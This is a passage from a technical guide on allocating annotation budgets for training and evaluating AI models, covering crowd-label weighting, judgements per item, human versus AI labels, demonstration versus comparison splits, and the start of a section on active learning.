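Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, asked how few answers a buyer needs when it knows nothing about the workers. In their model, every question has a yes-or-no answer and all questions are equally hard. Each worker has a fixed chance p of being right, does one batch and never returns. Every answer costs the same, and on average, workers are right more than half the time.

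The quality of such a crowd is q, the average of (2p − 1)² across its members. Someone who is always right contributes 1, Ana 0.64, Ben and Carl 0.04 each, and a coin-tosser 0. A large crowd with one Ana for every two Bens has q = 0.24. With good weighting, the number of answers per question needed to get the error rate down to ε grows in proportion to (1/q) × ln(1/ε). With a majority vote, it grows with 1/q² in the worst case. Halving q therefore doubles the answers needed with good weighting and can quadruple them with a majority vote.

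Their method assigns questions to workers at random and gives every worker a trust score. It scores each question by adding up the answers (+1 for yes, −1 for no), each weighted by the worker's trust score. It then raises a worker's trust score for each answer that agrees with the question's score and lowers it for each one that doesn't. This step leaves the worker's own answer out of the question's score, so that workers can't raise their own trust scores. After a few rounds, each question's score determines its final answer.

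Weighting beats a majority vote only if the answers overlap enough to show which workers are reliable. With ℓ answers per question and r questions per worker, the condition is (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1. At q = 0.24 and three answers per question, each worker must answer at least ten questions. Karger and colleagues tried the method with 28 workers on Mechanical Turk, who judged which of two colours was closer to a third. They estimated q at 0.175, which gave a predicted threshold of about five answers per question, but the method began to beat the majority vote at about eight.

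The theorem shows how cost grows but is a poor guide to how many answers to buy, because its upper and lower bounds are far apart. For q = 0.24 and an error rate of 5 per cent, the proof guarantees that 492 answers per question are enough, and it shows that fewer than about 5 are too few for the worst kind of crowd.

Karger and colleagues also proved that choosing each question based on earlier answers saves at most a constant factor in the worst case. This result depends on workers never returning and on all questions being equally hard. The network company's four engineers return every day, so the company can learn what each is good at and assign questions accordingly. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, dropped the assumption of equal difficulty and found that collecting more answers for the harder questions saves money.

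### When disagreement isn't error

The most serious objection to all these methods is that they treat disagreement as error. Suppose ten careful annotators compare short answers with detailed ones. They agree on half of the pairs, and on the other half seven prefer the short answer and three the detailed one. Dawid–Skene will treat the seven people's choices as correct. The other three then score 50 per cent, no better than chance, so their votes get a weight of zero. This discards honest opinions that the company paid for, and an AI trained on the result will learn that everybody likes short answers.

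More data would only increase the algorithm's confidence in this. Karger and colleagues say that one can define the truth as whatever most of the crowd would answer, and Khetan and Oh do define it that way. That may be a reasonable choice for the question "Which reply is friendlier?", but it is a bad one for "Will this command take the office offline?", because the one engineer who knows the product may be right and everyone else wrong.

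One response is to let items differ in ambiguity. In Khetan and Oh's model, each item has a probability s that a perfectly careful person would read it as a yes, and an annotator then reports that reading correctly with probability p. The chance of a yes vote is sp + (1 − s)(1 − p). With s = 0.8 and p = 0.9, this is 0.74. An item that is clearly a yes, judged by people who are right 74 per cent of the time, gives the same figure, so the votes on one item can't distinguish ambiguity from unreliable annotators. If the same people are almost always right on other items, this one is probably ambiguous.

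This model still treats each minority vote as random. If the same three people are repeatedly in the minority, they probably share a view. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) describes models that sort annotators into groups with similar error tables, with or without a fixed number of groups. In the example, such a model could identify the group of seven and the group of three and keep both sets of preferences.

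It still couldn't show whether the three are wrong. People who value detail and people who lazily pick the longer answer can cast identical votes. Asking the same question again a few weeks later helps a little, because someone who picks between two answers at random will contradict themselves about half the time. The 1979 data include repeated ratings from one anaesthetist, who rated every patient three times. But someone with different values will be consistent, and so will someone with a fixed misconception. To tell those two apart, the company needs evidence from outside the votes, such as the annotator's reasons or a test of whether the command works.

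Liu, Shi and Sun point out that the company has to choose whether to estimate an average preference, one for each group, or one for each user. It would still have to make this choice if it had perfect evidence. A sensible approach is to ask annotators about facts and preferences separately, weight the factual answers by each annotator's reliability, and keep the full spread of votes on preferences.

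Differences between annotators matter in evaluation even when none of them is wrong. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between two AI models by resampling real human ratings. One dataset had 350 conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value (the chance of a difference this large if the models were equally good) was 0.019 when the simulation treated each item's raters as unrelated to the next item's, and 0.045 when it tracked raters across items. In a dataset where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. The company can make this correction only if it records which annotator made each judgement.

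### Mistakes that annotators share

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that, given the true label, annotators make mistakes independently of one another. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model a simplification of reality that has proved very useful. But annotators who have never met can still make the same mistake, because they can be misled by the same confident, well-written wrong answer or consult the same chatbot. The usual defence of the assumption, given in *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018), is that crowd workers mostly don't know each other and so can't influence each other, which doesn't rule this out.

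If three independent annotators who are each 80 per cent accurate all say yes, the odds that the answer is yes are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent. If all three copied a chatbot that is right 80 per cent of the time, the odds are only 4 to 1, but the algorithm would still report high confidence. It would also give the copiers very high reliability scores, because they always agree with each other, and lower the score of an engineer who disagreed.

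High agreement between two annotators is only weak evidence that they share mistakes. Two independent annotators with 80 per cent accuracy agree 68 per cent of the time. If they agree 95 per cent of the time instead, they may be copying, or they may both be about 97 per cent accurate. Questions with known answers can show which is true. On 100 of them, two independent annotators with 80 per cent accuracy should both be wrong about 4 times. If they are both wrong 18 times, their mistakes have a common cause. With many annotators, the company can also compare each pair's agreement rate with the rate the fitted error tables predict, and look into the pairs that agree too often.

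A test question that nearly everyone fails deserves the same attention. *SemStyle* revised or removed a few that workers consistently got wrong. This makes sense if the answer key was wrong, but if the key was correct, the workers share a mistake that more votes would not catch, and deleting the question hides it. *SemStyle* also made new test questions from items on which all three annotators agreed. This takes little work, but if all three made the same mistake, it becomes the official answer, and later annotators who answer correctly are marked wrong. An engineer should therefore check a sample of the unanimous items as well as the disputed ones.

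## Deciding how many people should judge each item

Reliability weights help the network company combine several people's judgements of one answer, but each repeat judgement uses money that could have paid for a judgement of a different answer. With 600 judgements, the company can have one engineer mark each of 600 answers or three engineers mark each of 200. Published advice ranges from one judgement per item to more than a hundred, mostly because the studies measure different things.

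### The items-against-judgements formula

Suppose the company wants an average, such as the share of answers that engineers mark as wrong. The estimate is uncertain partly because some answers are worse than others (the item variance) and partly because engineers disagree about the same answer (the judgement variance). With N random items and K independent judgements of each, the variance of the average is

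(item variance + judgement variance / K) / N

Raising K shrinks only the judgement variance, while raising N shrinks everything. If only judgements cost money, K should therefore be 1. But preparing an item can cost money too, so the total cost is N(c_item + K × c_judgement). For a fixed budget, the variance is then proportional to

(item variance + judgement variance / K) × (c_item + K × c_judgement)

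Multiplying this out gives two terms that depend on K. One is K × c_judgement × item variance, which grows with K, and the other is c_item × judgement variance / K, which falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

K = √[(c_item / c_judgement) × (judgement variance / item variance)]

Suppose someone has to rebuild the customer's network in a lab, at $225, before an engineer can test the AI's answer for $25. An item then costs nine times as much as a judgement. If the two variances are equal, the best K is √9 = 3. With a budget of $9,000 and both variances set to 1, the choices look like this:

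| Judgements per item | Items | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.044 |
| 9 | 20 | 0.056 |

Nine judgements per item are no better than one. The exact number matters little near the best value, since using two or five judgements per item raises the variance by at most 5 per cent above its minimum.

Most items are much cheaper than this because the AI has already answered thousands of questions. If fetching an old answer costs 25 cents, the formula gives K = 0.1, and the lecture notes *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025) advise using 1 instead. Because K must be a whole number, a second judgement is worth buying only when the formula gives more than √2 (about 1.4).

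The formula comes from survey sampling, where it often gives much larger numbers. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, used it to decide how many women to interview in each area. The best number was 18 to 20, because adding an area typically cost 20 to 25 times as much as an interview and only about 6 per cent of the variation lay between areas. Engineers who read the same answer usually agree far more than neighbours do, so another judgement of that answer adds less information than another interview in the same area.

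*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies the same variance formula to an AI that answers each test question several times, and shows that the benefit of repeats shrinks quickly. If question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions cuts it by half.

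### Choosing the better of two models

Suppose the company wants to keep the more accurate of two autoraters that mark answers as right or wrong. It plans to collect human labels and choose the autorater that agrees with them more often. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that, if the budget is large enough, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better model, even though a majority vote of three people would remove some bad labels.

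A rough calculation shows why. If each label is right 80 per cent of the time, the better autorater's expected lead is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 of what it would be with perfect labels. A majority of three is right 89.6 per cent of the time, which raises that fraction to 0.79, a gain of 32 per cent. Spreading the same labels over three times as many items instead makes the lead √3 times as large relative to random error, a gain of 73 per cent. The gain from a three-person majority can't exceed 50 per cent, however accurate each label is. Neither this calculation nor the theorem, which holds only for large budgets, proves the result for finite samples. Dorner and Hardt therefore also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings, some with very few items, and found that one label per item was consistently best.

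The result can fail if annotators' mistakes favour the worse model. Suppose the better autorater alone is right on 6 per cent of answers, and the worse one alone is right on another 4 per cent. Annotators find the 6 per cent confusing and label them correctly 60 per cent of the time, but they label the 4 per cent correctly 90 per cent of the time. The worse autorater will then agree with the labels more often, and labelling more answers once each will make the company more confident in the wrong choice. Taking a majority of three votes doesn't fix this. It takes more than 20 votes per answer before the better autorater agrees with the labels more often. If annotators are wrong more than half the time on the confusing answers, extra votes make the problem worse.

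Dorner and Hardt also make exceptions for items that are expensive to obtain and for companies that need a model's exact error rate. Suppose 10 per cent of the AI's answers are wrong and annotators are 90 per cent accurate on both right and wrong answers. The annotators will mark 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of answers as wrong, however many they judge. Taking the majority of three judgements per answer lowers this to 12 per cent. If the company knows how accurate its annotators are, it can instead keep single judgements and correct the average: (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10.

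Ratings of real translations point the same way. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in 15 German and 13 Chinese versions of 181 English documents. Three translators rated every version, producing nearly 140,000 ratings of short segments. The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and called a ranking stable if a repeat of the study agreed with every significant difference in the original. Rankings were consistently more stable when studies collected one rating per translation than when they collected two per translation on half as many documents. The raters were experts, so the result may not carry over to crowd workers.

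The same data showed a bigger improvement at no extra cost. When one translator rated every version of a document, the German rankings were about twice as stable as when the researchers assigned translations without this rule. With the rule, a harsh rater marks down all the systems together, which leaves their order mostly unchanged. If the network company compares two versions of its AI, the same engineer should judge both answers to a question.

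### Measuring the spread of opinion

Sometimes the company wants an AI to predict how opinion divides, for instance that 60 per cent of customers prefer a short answer and 40 per cent a detailed one. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how many judgements it takes to compare two models' ability to do this.

The researchers fitted a simulation to five sets of human ratings. In the simulation, model A's responses have the same spread as people's, while model B's spread is distorted. They varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500, and looked for the smallest total that showed a significant difference between A and B. They used several measures, including accuracy, which compares only the most common response to each item, and total variation, which adds up the differences in the share of every response, so a 60–40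 split and an 80–20 split are 0.4 apart.

| What people rated | Accuracy: total ratings (per item) | Total variation: total ratings (per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness, across 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

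Measuring accuracy mostly takes one or two ratings per item, while measuring total variation takes dozens. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) therefore recommend using more items to measure agreement with the majority and more raters, often over ten per item, to capture the range of opinion. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) also found that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures.

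In the 60–40 example, the wrong AI scores better on single judgements because one person's vote always looks like a 100–0 split. Measured against single votes, the AI that correctly predicts 60–40 has an average total variation of 0.96, while the AI that predicts 100–0 has a lower figure, 0.80. With ten votes per item, the correct AI's figure falls to about 0.24 and the other's stays at 0.80.

The company can avoid this problem by using a different measure, the squared difference between the predicted probability of "short" and each single vote (1 for short, 0 for detailed). The correct AI then averages 0.24 and the other 0.40, so the correct AI gets the better score even with one vote per item, as long as there are enough items. The company therefore needs many judgements per item only if it chooses a measure that requires them, or if it wants to know which items people disagree about.

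The large numbers in the table also need some caution because they leave few items in the test. A total of 1,000 ratings at 120 per item covers only eight comments, and 250 ratings at 240 per item cover a single tweet. So few items can be enough in the simulation because model B is distorted on every item. A real AI might answer well about passwords and terribly about routers, and a test of eight answers could miss routers. The best number of ratings per item also depends on the goal. In the same simulations, one to eight ratings per item gave the narrowest confidence intervals for total variation on these five sets.

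### When the same people judge many items

The formula treats every judgement as if it came from a new person. But an unusually strict engineer is strict about every answer, so having the same engineers judge more answers doesn't average this out. Suppose engineers' rates of marking answers wrong have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If we use the average of four engineers to estimate the rate for engineers in general, the standard error is at least 4/√4 = 2 points, however many answers they mark.

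This is why the required budgets rose when Pandita and colleagues tracked annotators from item to item. On the toxicity comments, measuring the average distance from people's spread of opinion took at least 1,000 ratings instead of 500, and the best number per comment rose from 9 to 20. On the chatbot conversations, 1,000 ratings were enough either way, but the best number per conversation rose from 40 to 100. When the simulated models were closer in quality, even 50,000 ratings of these conversations didn't reliably separate them on accuracy.

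The choice of measure doesn't fully explain why the results differ. For accuracy on the chatbot conversations, the best design in *Forest vs Tree* was one rating per item and 1,000 in total. In the follow-up it was 40 per item and 5,000 in total, even without tracking annotators. The two simulations distort model B in different ways, which may account for some of the gap. Both also collect as many responses per item from each AI model as there are human raters, and use the most common one. Adding raters per item therefore changes the AI's answer as well as the human label. Dorner and Hardt keep each model's answer fixed, which is closer to how a company's AI works if it answers each customer once.

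### Training data

For training, the evidence mostly favours one judgement per item. In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) compared two ways of using 12,000 labels, either labelling 12,000 examples once or labelling 4,000 examples three times and taking a majority vote. Labelling once scored higher on all four language tasks and with all three models they tried. In detecting offensive statements, for instance, the average score was 81.5 with one label per example and 80.4 with three.

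As a compromise, they also labelled 10,000 examples once, trained a model, and collected two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples the model fitted worst. This scored 81.6 on offensive statements and 59.1 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 81.5 and 58.7 for labelling everything once. These gains are small, and a method that corrected for label errors during training did slightly better on both tasks without any repeat labels.

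Collecting several labels per example can be better when labels are very unreliable. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, proved that labelling many examples once is better when annotators' quality is above a threshold. Their algorithm can estimate each annotator's quality even when no two people have judged the same example.

Preference data usually has one judgement per comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) had four judgements for each comparison and kept one at random to match this practice. A reward model can still learn about divided opinion from single judgements. If people split 70–30 on a certain kind of comparison, the split shows up when ten people each judge a different example of that kind, provided the model treats the examples as similar.

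### A rule for choosing the number

| Use | Judgements per item |
|---|---|
| Training | One, with repeats for suspicious items if annotators are unreliable |
| Comparing models or estimating an average, cheap items | One |
| Estimating an average, expensive items | The number from the formula |
| Measuring how opinion is spread on each item | More than ten, on enough items to cover every important topic |
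| Writing a test question or answer key | As many as it takes to be confident of that one answer |

A small pilot in which several people judge each item should come first, because a company that buys only one judgement per item can't see how much its annotators disagree. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, had nine crowd workers label each of 300 images, then drew random subsets of the labels to see how accurate cheaper designs would have been.

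Two judgements per item are enough to use the formula. Suppose two engineers each mark the same 100 answers, call 18 per cent of them wrong on average, and disagree on 18. For yes-or-no judgements, the judgement variance is half the disagreement rate of 0.18, or 0.09. The total variance is 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.148, so the item variance is 0.148 − 0.09 = 0.058. The best K is then √(0.09/0.058), or about 1.25, times the square root of the cost ratio.

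With only 100 answers, that 1.25 could plausibly be from 0.7 to 2.5. Across that whole range, the best K is 1 for answers that cost 25 cents to fetch. For the $225 lab set-ups, the best K could be from 2 to 8, but choosing 4 would raise the variance by at most about 10 per cent above the minimum.

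## Dividing the training money among kinds of label

Suppose the network company sets aside $10,000 for training labels. At the running costs in the earlier example, that buys about 300 judgements from engineers or 9,400 less reliable ones from crowd workers. The engineers could write good answers instead of judging the AI's, or another AI could label everything for about a cent an item. The best choice depends on the size of the budget, because the kinds of label that help most at first often stop helping sooner than the others.

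### Few good labels or many poor ones

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, trained Llama-3 8B, a small model by today's standards, on yes-or-no versions of standard language tests. They assigned a cost of $1 to each good label, which came from the answer key, and 10 cents to each poor label, which came from a much smaller AI model. They trained Llama on the poor labels first and then on the good ones.

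Spending everything on poor labels worked best with budgets up to $64. A mixture of poor and good labels worked best at $256 and $512, and good labels alone worked best from $1,024. These boundaries are averages over five tasks. The table gives the best accuracy on three tasks, where guessing would score 50 per cent, and the last column is calculated from the prices.

| Budget | Accuracy | Poor labels, share of all labels | Poor labels, share of the money |
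|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

With a budget of $257, nine in ten labels in the best mixture are poor, but they take only about half the money. With $1,025, the best mixture still includes some poor labels, but they take so little of the money that the plan is close to buying only good ones.

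A trained model makes mistakes because it has seen too few examples and because some of its labels were wrong. Buying more labels of the same quality helps only with the shortage of examples. Suppose good labels cost $1 each and poor ones 10 cents, that n good labels leave an error rate of 2/√n, and that using poor labels adds 10 percentage points however many the company buys. With $64, the company gets an error rate of 25 per cent from 64 good labels or 18 per cent from 640 poor ones. With $1,024, it gets 6 per cent from good labels and 12 per cent from poor ones. Good labels give the lower error rate once the budget exceeds about $187.

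A mixture of poor and good labels can beat either kind alone because poor labels are accurate enough to teach the model roughly what the task is. After that, more poor labels add little, and the money is better spent on good labels, which correct mistakes. This applies the equal-marginal-value rule within the training budget.

Since a good label costs $1 in this experiment, each budget in dollars equals the number of good labels it could buy. At $33.83 per engineer's judgement, the $1,024 boundary becomes about $35,000, and the company's $10,000 falls in the range where a mixture did best. The boundaries also depend on the quality of the labels. When a better AI model supplied the poor labels, mixing had less of an advantage because training on the poor labels alone worked better. Putting two labelled examples in front of each question was a cheap way to improve accuracy. With a $65 budget,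 it raised accuracy from 70 to 75 per cent, most of the way to what the method without examples achieved with four times the budget.

*How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) finds a similar pattern with a different kind of cheap data. The study trained simple models to sort texts in African languages by topic. When there were only 25 to 100 labels in the target language, adding labelled news articles in other African languages made those labels worth several times their number. With more than a few hundred labels in the target language, the added articles reduced accuracy.

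Wrong labels may do more harm in reinforcement learning with an answer key, where a program rewards the AI for matching the listed answer. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the key rose, with measurable losses when 20 to 30 per cent were wrong. When half were wrong, algorithms meant to improve on the standard algorithm did 3.1 to 7.3 per cent worse than the standard algorithm with a clean key. The experiment varied the share of errors but not the price of answers, so it doesn't settle whether ten doubtful answers are worth more than one checked answer. It does suggest paying somebody to check the key before buying more questions.

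Mallen and Belrose's boundaries probably don't carry over unchanged to a 2026 system. Their tasks had yes-or-no answers and mostly drew on knowledge the model already had. They also found that larger models needed fewer labels. The network company's AI may never have seen the quirks of the company's products. If so, it has more to learn, and crowd workers who don't know the products either could teach it the wrong thing.

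### Example answers or comparisons

An engineer can write an example answer, called a demonstration, or compare two answers that the AI wrote. Raghavendra and colleagues studied this choice in more than 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tasks were summarising, giving helpful replies, following instructions and school mathematics, with up to 20,000 examples for each.

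Example answers alone did best when the budget was below about 1,000 examples. Above that, the best share for comparisons grew, often to three quarters of the budget. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them example answers, did about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them example answers, so choosing the right split could save a lot of labelling.

Dropping example answers entirely hurt results, especially in mathematics. With 10,000 examples in total, spending under 10 per cent of the budget on example answers, and training on them before the comparisons, raised mathematics scores by 15 to 20 per cent compared with using only comparisons. The untrained model often replied to a problem with just a number, while the training data worked through the steps. Direct preference optimisation, the training method in these runs, penalises the model for drifting from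 its starting version. If that version rarely writes out steps, the penalty makes it harder for the comparisons to teach the model to do so. Training on a few example answers first produces a starting version that writes out steps more often, and the comparisons can then improve its reasoning. Weakening the penalty also helped slightly, which supports this explanation.

*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting what proteins do. It splits 20,000 examples between example answers and reinforcement learning. Using 20% for example answers and 80% for reinforcement learning scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the reverse split scored 0.88. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0.77, and example answers alone scored 0.28. The reinforcement learning did not use people's comparisons, so the result supports the general idea of starting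 briefly with example answers more than any particular split.

Relative prices have a limited effect on the best split. Raghavendra and colleagues varied the price of an example answer from a fifth to ten times that of a comparison. After some initial example answers, comparisons were usually the better buy. Example answers kept their advantage only when the budget was small or they were much cheaper than comparisons.

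For the network company, an example answer that takes half an hour to write costs about $63, and a 12-minute comparison costs about $25. Its $10,000 would buy roughly 160 example answers or 390 comparisons. Both numbers are well below 1,000, so the 2025 results favour example answers. But those experiments started from models with no conversational training, and a company in 2026 will usually start from one that already answers questions well. It may need far fewer example answers, or none, unless it wants a style of answer that the model rarely produces.

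Newer work also suggests that the exact split matters less than it seemed. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models of up to 14 billion parameters and looked for every split that came close to the best one. On most tasks, splits covering 55 to 75 per cent of the possible range scored within 10 per cent of the best. This near-best range generally widened as example answers became more expensive.

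That tolerance is generous, though. If the best split scores 80, one that scores 72 still counts as close, and eight points could be more than the whole benefit of training. On the helpfulness task, one model scored about 2.0 before training and about 2.3 after it, so a split that raised the score by only 0.07 would count as close. A company should set the tolerance as a share of the improvement rather than of the final score.

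Comparisons also have limits that remain however the budget is split. The scaling law from Aouad and colleagues depends on either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the amount of drift that training allows, whichever is smaller. If the drift limit is already smaller, more comparisons add almost nothing.

Comparisons can't fully replace direct labels either, because they don't show when both answers are wrong. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows that statistical estimates always require some true labels, and that comparisons are worth adding only if they provide enough information for their price.

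### Human or AI labels

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI-made preference data at equal cost, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They assumed that a human comparison cost $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowd workers. An AI-made comparison cost about 1 cent for helpful replies and 2 cents for summaries, including the cost of having the AI write the text. At those prices, $1,000 would buy 769 human comparisons or nearly 100,000 AI-made ones about helpfulness.

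The AI-made data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. The human data did little for helpfulness at $1,000. At $13,000 it beat the best helpfulness result from AI-made data for two of the three models, but it never matched the AI-made data on summaries. A small amount of human data could also do harm. One model's summaries were preferred to reference summaries 41 per cent of the time before training, and 20 per cent of the time after training on 230 human comparisons. The model needed about 6,000 comparisons, or $7,800, to return to 41 per cent.

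An AI judge decided which answers won, so it might have favoured models that learned from AI. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons per task, and the judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. A bigger limitation is that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the AI-made data. Training on data from a leading 2026 model would probably raise performance to a higher plateau, but each item would cost more. That model still couldn't correctly label answers about the network company's unpublished product faults unless someone told it about them.

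Human data also varied a lot in quality. One dataset treated the higher-scoring of two Reddit comments on the same post as the better one. Models trained on it got worse, probably because people also upvote jokes and comments they see early.

Mixing human and AI-made data almost always did worse than using the better source alone, in tests that spent 95 to 99 per cent of a $13,000 budget on human data. For Llama's summaries, the mixtures won 52 to 56 per cent of comparisons, against 59 per cent for human data and 72 per cent for AI-made data. But the mixtures combined two separate datasets, and nobody selected the items that most needed a human label. Human labels can help more if they replace the AI's worst mistakes.

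HyPER, a method by Miranda and colleagues, chooses the mixture of human and AI labels by predicting how well a reward model trained on it will score on a test. Developers first train reward models on various mixtures and record their test scores. They then fit a second model that predicts the score from the kinds of items that people labelled. Suppose it predicts that 100 human labels on router questions would add 0.8 points and 100 on billing questions would add 0.1. The company should send people the router questions, even if the AI makes mistakes on both. The method's weakness is that it accounts only for what the test measures, so if the test has no router questions, HyPER could lead the company to send people the billing questions instead.

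*Trace-Aware Routing for Cost-Effective Human–AI Collaborative Labeling*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a way to identify doubtful labels while the AI is still working on them. AI labellers often write out their reasoning before giving a label, for instance when checking whether a generated image matches its description. A router reads this reasoning step by step and estimates how likely a person would be to disagree with the AI. If the estimate is high enough, the router stops the AI and sends the item to a person. Stopping early saves computing, but stopping too early sends people items that the AI would have labelled correctly. The method improved accuracy over several alternatives with the same human budget. It depends on the written reasoning showing signs that the label may be wrong, so the router may miss errors that the AI explains confidently.

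*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much selective human labelling helps a model trained to predict the preferences of many different people. A small model supplied the initial labels, and three stronger models estimated where those labels were wrong. If the small model is 90 per cent sure that someone prefers A, but the stronger models on average give A 50 per cent, the expected squared error of the small model's label is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41. If the stronger models also give A 90 per cent, the expected error is 0.09, so the human label should go to the first case.

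Replacing 20 per cent of the AI labels in this way closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. If that held for the network company, it could label 1,000 items with AI for about $10 and pay engineers $6,766 to relabel 200 of them, instead of $33,830 to label all 1,000. But the experiment used synthetic preferences, not real people's answers, so real savings may be smaller. The method also gave extra weight to a chosen group and to people whose preferences the AI predicted badly, so a company that cares only about the average could choose different items to relabel.

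Checking labels also matters at very large scale. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a smaller starting set produced almost no improvement. Performance rose steadily when the added data was checked, with people verifying fewer than 500,000 comparisons and an automatic process filtering tens of millions more. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison, human verification would have cost at most $350,000.

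### Finding the right mixture with a pilot

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. The reasons behind the results, such as models learning the errors in poor labels, probably apply to larger models too. The dollar thresholds and best splits may not, so a company has to find its own.

A pilot is easiest to run for a model that marks answers right or wrong. Once engineers have marked a test set, the company can score every version against it without paying for more labels. A model that writes answers needs new judgements for each version, unless a program can check the answers.

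Suppose the company wants such a model and tries different numbers of crowd and engineer labels. The accuracies here are invented, and each crowd label costs $1.06 and each engineer label $33.83.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Cost beyond 600 crowd labels | Gain per extra $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 crowd | 72% | – | – |
| 1,200 crowd | 74% | $636 | 0.3 points |
| 600 crowd and 40 engineer | 78% | $1,353 | 0.4 points |

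If 300 crowd labels gave 64 per cent, the next 300 added 8 points for $318, or 2.5 points per $100. Crowd labels were clearly the better buy up to 600. After that, engineers' labels are slightly better value, so the company should start mixing the two. It should also train a version on the engineers' labels alone. If that version does as well as the mixture, the crowd labels are no longer helping. The pilot labels can go into the final training set, so most of the money spent on the pilot isn't lost.

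A difference of 0.1 points per $100 is too small to trust. If two versions disagree on 20 per cent of 400 test answers, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.2/400), or 2.2 points. The company should use a larger test set if it can, and repeat the training with different random selections of labels. *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* warns that even three selections can mislead when each has only 25 labels, because a selection may miss a whole category.

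Wang and colleagues recommend choosing the split between example answers and comparisons by testing five splits, from 0 to 100 per cent example answers, on the smallest model in the same family. The company keeps the splits that score within 5 per cent of the best and uses the middle of their range for the larger model. In the paper's tests, the chosen split scored within 5 per cent of the larger model's best in 94.3 per cent of cases. An equal split did so in only 20 to 60 per cent of cases in the three settings compared. The five small runs cost about $2 in computing.

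Labels are the main expense, because testing both extremes of a 10,000-example budget takes 10,000 example answers and 10,000 comparisons, twice as many labels as the company planned to buy. It could use AI-generated labels instead, which would cost about $34 at the prices Raghavendra and colleagues paid, but the best split for those may not be the best for engineers' labels. The method is also less reliable below 5,000 examples, where results were noisy. With only a few hundred labels, the company should test the splits directly on the model it plans to use.

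To choose between human and AI labels, the company can add AI labels until the score stops rising, then have engineers relabel the items that the AI probably got wrong. If the score rises again, the AI's labelling mistakes were limiting it. Banerjee and colleagues also found a free warning sign, the share of answers that stop mid-sentence. For one model, that share rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent as extra AI-made data cut the model's win rate from 88 to 79 per cent. A sharp rise is a good reason to run a full test, but a steady share doesn't prove that adding more data is safe.

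## Choosing which comparisons people should label

The network company's $10,000 buys about 300 judgements from engineers, but the company has far more comparisons they could label. If 30 AI models answer the same customer question, that question alone gives 435 pairs of answers to compare. Active learning means choosing the comparisons whose labels should help most.

In active learning, the company fits a reward model to the comparisons it already has, uses the model to score the unlabelled ones, buys judgements of those with the highest scores, and fits the model again, repeating this until the money runs out. Preference data breaks three assumptions of the traditional loop, which Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) identify in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*: that every item has one true label, that the annotator always gives it, and that every label costs the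 same.

### Why close comparisons look informative

Let g be the gap between the scores of answers A and B, and let p be the chance under the Bradley–Terry formula that an engineer picks A. Training pushes g up with strength 1 − p if the engineer picks A, and down with strength p if the engineer picks B. These pushes cancel out on average, but their average squared size is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

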